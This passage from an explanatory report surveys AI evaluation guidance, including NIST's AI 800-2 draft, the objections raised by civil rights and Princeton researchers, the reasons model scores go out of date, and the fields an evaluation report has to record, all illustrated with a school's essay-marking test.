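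This flexibility keeps evaluations relevant but does little to guarantee their quality. A school could complete all four stages while testing only the models' spelling. Two schools could also both follow the method and still get results that can't be compared.

NIST also has a programme with common items, the AI Technology Evaluation, which it announced in July 2026 and which tests models on hidden data. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Participation is voluntary, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because there are still few datasets and tasks (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Common items make scores comparable, but items in these three fields can't help anyone choose a model to mark school essays.

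Formal international standards are further off. NIST is writing "zero drafts", texts it hopes standards bodies will turn into formal standards. It is working on two of the four topics it first offered. NIST has released a public draft on documenting models and datasets, which lists fields that developers should or could fill in. The text on testing was still an outline in the summer of 2026, almost a year after the deadline for comments on it. NIST intends it as a general framework that will fit with present and future testing standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. NIST expects that both texts will probably change again during formal standardisation.

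The European Union has gone furthest towards imposing obligations, though on developers rather than buyers. According to the Network's guide, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound in itself), external validity (its results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can repeat it). These requirements concern the quality of evidence and can apply to very different tests.

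Separate guidance is appearing for different types of evaluation. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people carry out a task. Comments are open until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and NIST's centre for this work has changed its name to match, so the official terms are still changing too.

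### Two objections to the NIST draft

Critics of AI 800-2 have asked for more common content. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that an evaluation can follow the draft carefully and still miss discrimination. NFHA had used the draft's approach to test whether several language models steered buyers by race when recommending homes. It concluded that the most important decisions were the initial ones about what to measure, for which the draft gives no explicit guidance on civil rights.

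The coalition wants evaluations in high-stakes fields, including education, to test for two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, where a model responds differently to identical requests because of a person's protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The other is disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group even if nobody mentions the characteristic. The school could test for the first by changing the name on an essay, and for the second by comparing marking errors across groups of pupils. The coalition would also involve legal and compliance teams, report results by group and continue monitoring after deployment.

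There is a good case for making these tests common. Discrimination law already fixes part of the meaning of fairness, which Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave to each organisation. A common requirement would also reach organisations that might otherwise overlook fairness. However, the coalition asks NIST to "require" tests in voluntary guidance, so the change would work only if buyers or regulators insisted on it. The letter also describes its housing test but gives no results, so readers can't tell how much discrimination it found.

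The second objection is that the NIST draft focuses too much on what models can do and too little on whether they do it reliably. Researchers at Princeton University make this argument in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task. They measured consistency between attempts, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how serious its failures are).

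Two models can be equally accurate but need very different supervision. Suppose each marks 70 of 100 answers correctly. If one always fails on the same 30, which all involve graphs, teachers can mark those themselves, but if the other fails on a different 30 each time, they have to check everything. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also studied agents, which may fail in ways that a model writing short comments does not.

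They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an option to weigh against cost. That is reasonable for tests that software can score cheaply. But if the school's teachers had to score five runs by hand, their 180 hours would become 900. A workable rule for a small organisation would be to repeat a random sample of items and have people score only those. Software could compare repeated marks at almost no cost.

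When NIST's centre released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, and its announcements up to early December included no reply. The Network's July guide recommends several attempts per item, but still presents the number as something to balance against the budget. The guide does not require testing for discrimination.

### Why scores expire

Even if a standard fixed every detail of an evaluation, the results could soon be out of date because developers keep releasing new models. NIST's centre assessed GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model released on June 16, 2026. Its successor came out 59 days later, on August 14. The assessment remains true of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 is no longer the developer's newest model.

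A model's score can also become inaccurate even if the model's name stays the same. The Network warns that different companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, for example by compressing it to save computing or by limiting how much text it can take in. A provider can change these settings at any time. The Network advises evaluators to run a few items first and compare the results with published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean they are testing a degraded version.

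Judge models also change. The housing alliance found that its evaluation could break if the provider withdrew the judge model, and it recommends planning ahead for a replacement. Its staff also checked the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

Gilda and Gilda propose attaching an expiry date to every score, along with a statement of where it applies and how strong the evidence is. A crowd worker's rating might last for weeks, a controlled study with people for months and a mathematical proof indefinitely. Once a score expired, readers would treat it as uncertain rather than wrong. Gilda and Gilda anticipate that teams might rerun a test just to renew the date, and they have not yet tested how quickly scores go out of date.

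A fixed date is also a crude guide. A score for an openly available model that the school runs on its own computers could remain accurate for years, while one for a hosted model could expire overnight. The school would do better to link each check to a change:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider updated the model | Run the items again on that model |
| The judge | Re-mark the 20 saved comments and repeat the check against teachers; if the marks shift, rescore every model |
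| The rubric | Rescore the saved answers from every model, with no new runs |
| The teachers' instructions or tools | Test a sample, then everything if the results differ |
| The items leaked | Write new ones and test every model on them |
| The use, for example if pupils start questioning the model directly | Return to the stakeholders and the definitions |

An expiry date is still useful as a reminder, because the provider may change something without the school knowing. The school could check the judge by re-marking the 20 comments each term, and check the model by sending it 20 old items.

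### What a report has to record

Another team can repeat an evaluation only if it knows exactly what the first team did. The Network's guide lists most of the technical details to record. The entries below on stakeholders, human scorers and the final decision come from the problems a team has to solve in an evaluation like the school's.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, the deployment setting, and what each dimension includes and excludes |
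| Stakeholders | Whom the team asked, in which roles, and which concerns it left out and why |
| Model | Exact version, provider, date of the run and any known details of how the provider serves it |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits, tools, and whether safeguards were on |
| Prompts | The full instructions and templates |
| Items | Source, number, language, method of selection, and which ones the team used for tuning |
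| Scoring rule | The rubric and its version, the points, and how verdicts combine into a score |
| Human scorers | Number, role, instructions, and whether they knew which model wrote each answer |
| Model judge | Exact version, prompt, full logs, and the counts of agreement and disagreement with people for each model |
| Results | Every answer and verdict, attempts per item, and margins of error |
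| Code | The exact version, and a log of what the team tried, changed or discarded |
| Decision | Weights, floors, who set them and when |
| Cost | Tokens, prices on the day, and hours of staff time |

The format of the record needs a version number too. Gilda and Gilda revised their format 13 times in five weeks while building a test for AI agents, each time because a later analysis needed a field they had not saved. A mismatch between two parts of their software also caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. Their ordinary software tests missed this error, and they found it only by searching the stored data.

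The school may be unable to publish the whole record, because it can't release its pupils' work and putting its items online would risk leakage. It could publish the rubric, the settings and a few retyped examples, and let another team see the rest under an agreement. Publishing digital fingerprints of the private items, as Gumus did, would make any later changes to them detectable.

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that another team will get the same answers. The Network notes that a model's output can vary even with randomness set to zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests together. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. If the school has kept all the answers, another team can still check the scoring by applying the rubric to them, but it can no longer check how the model would answer.
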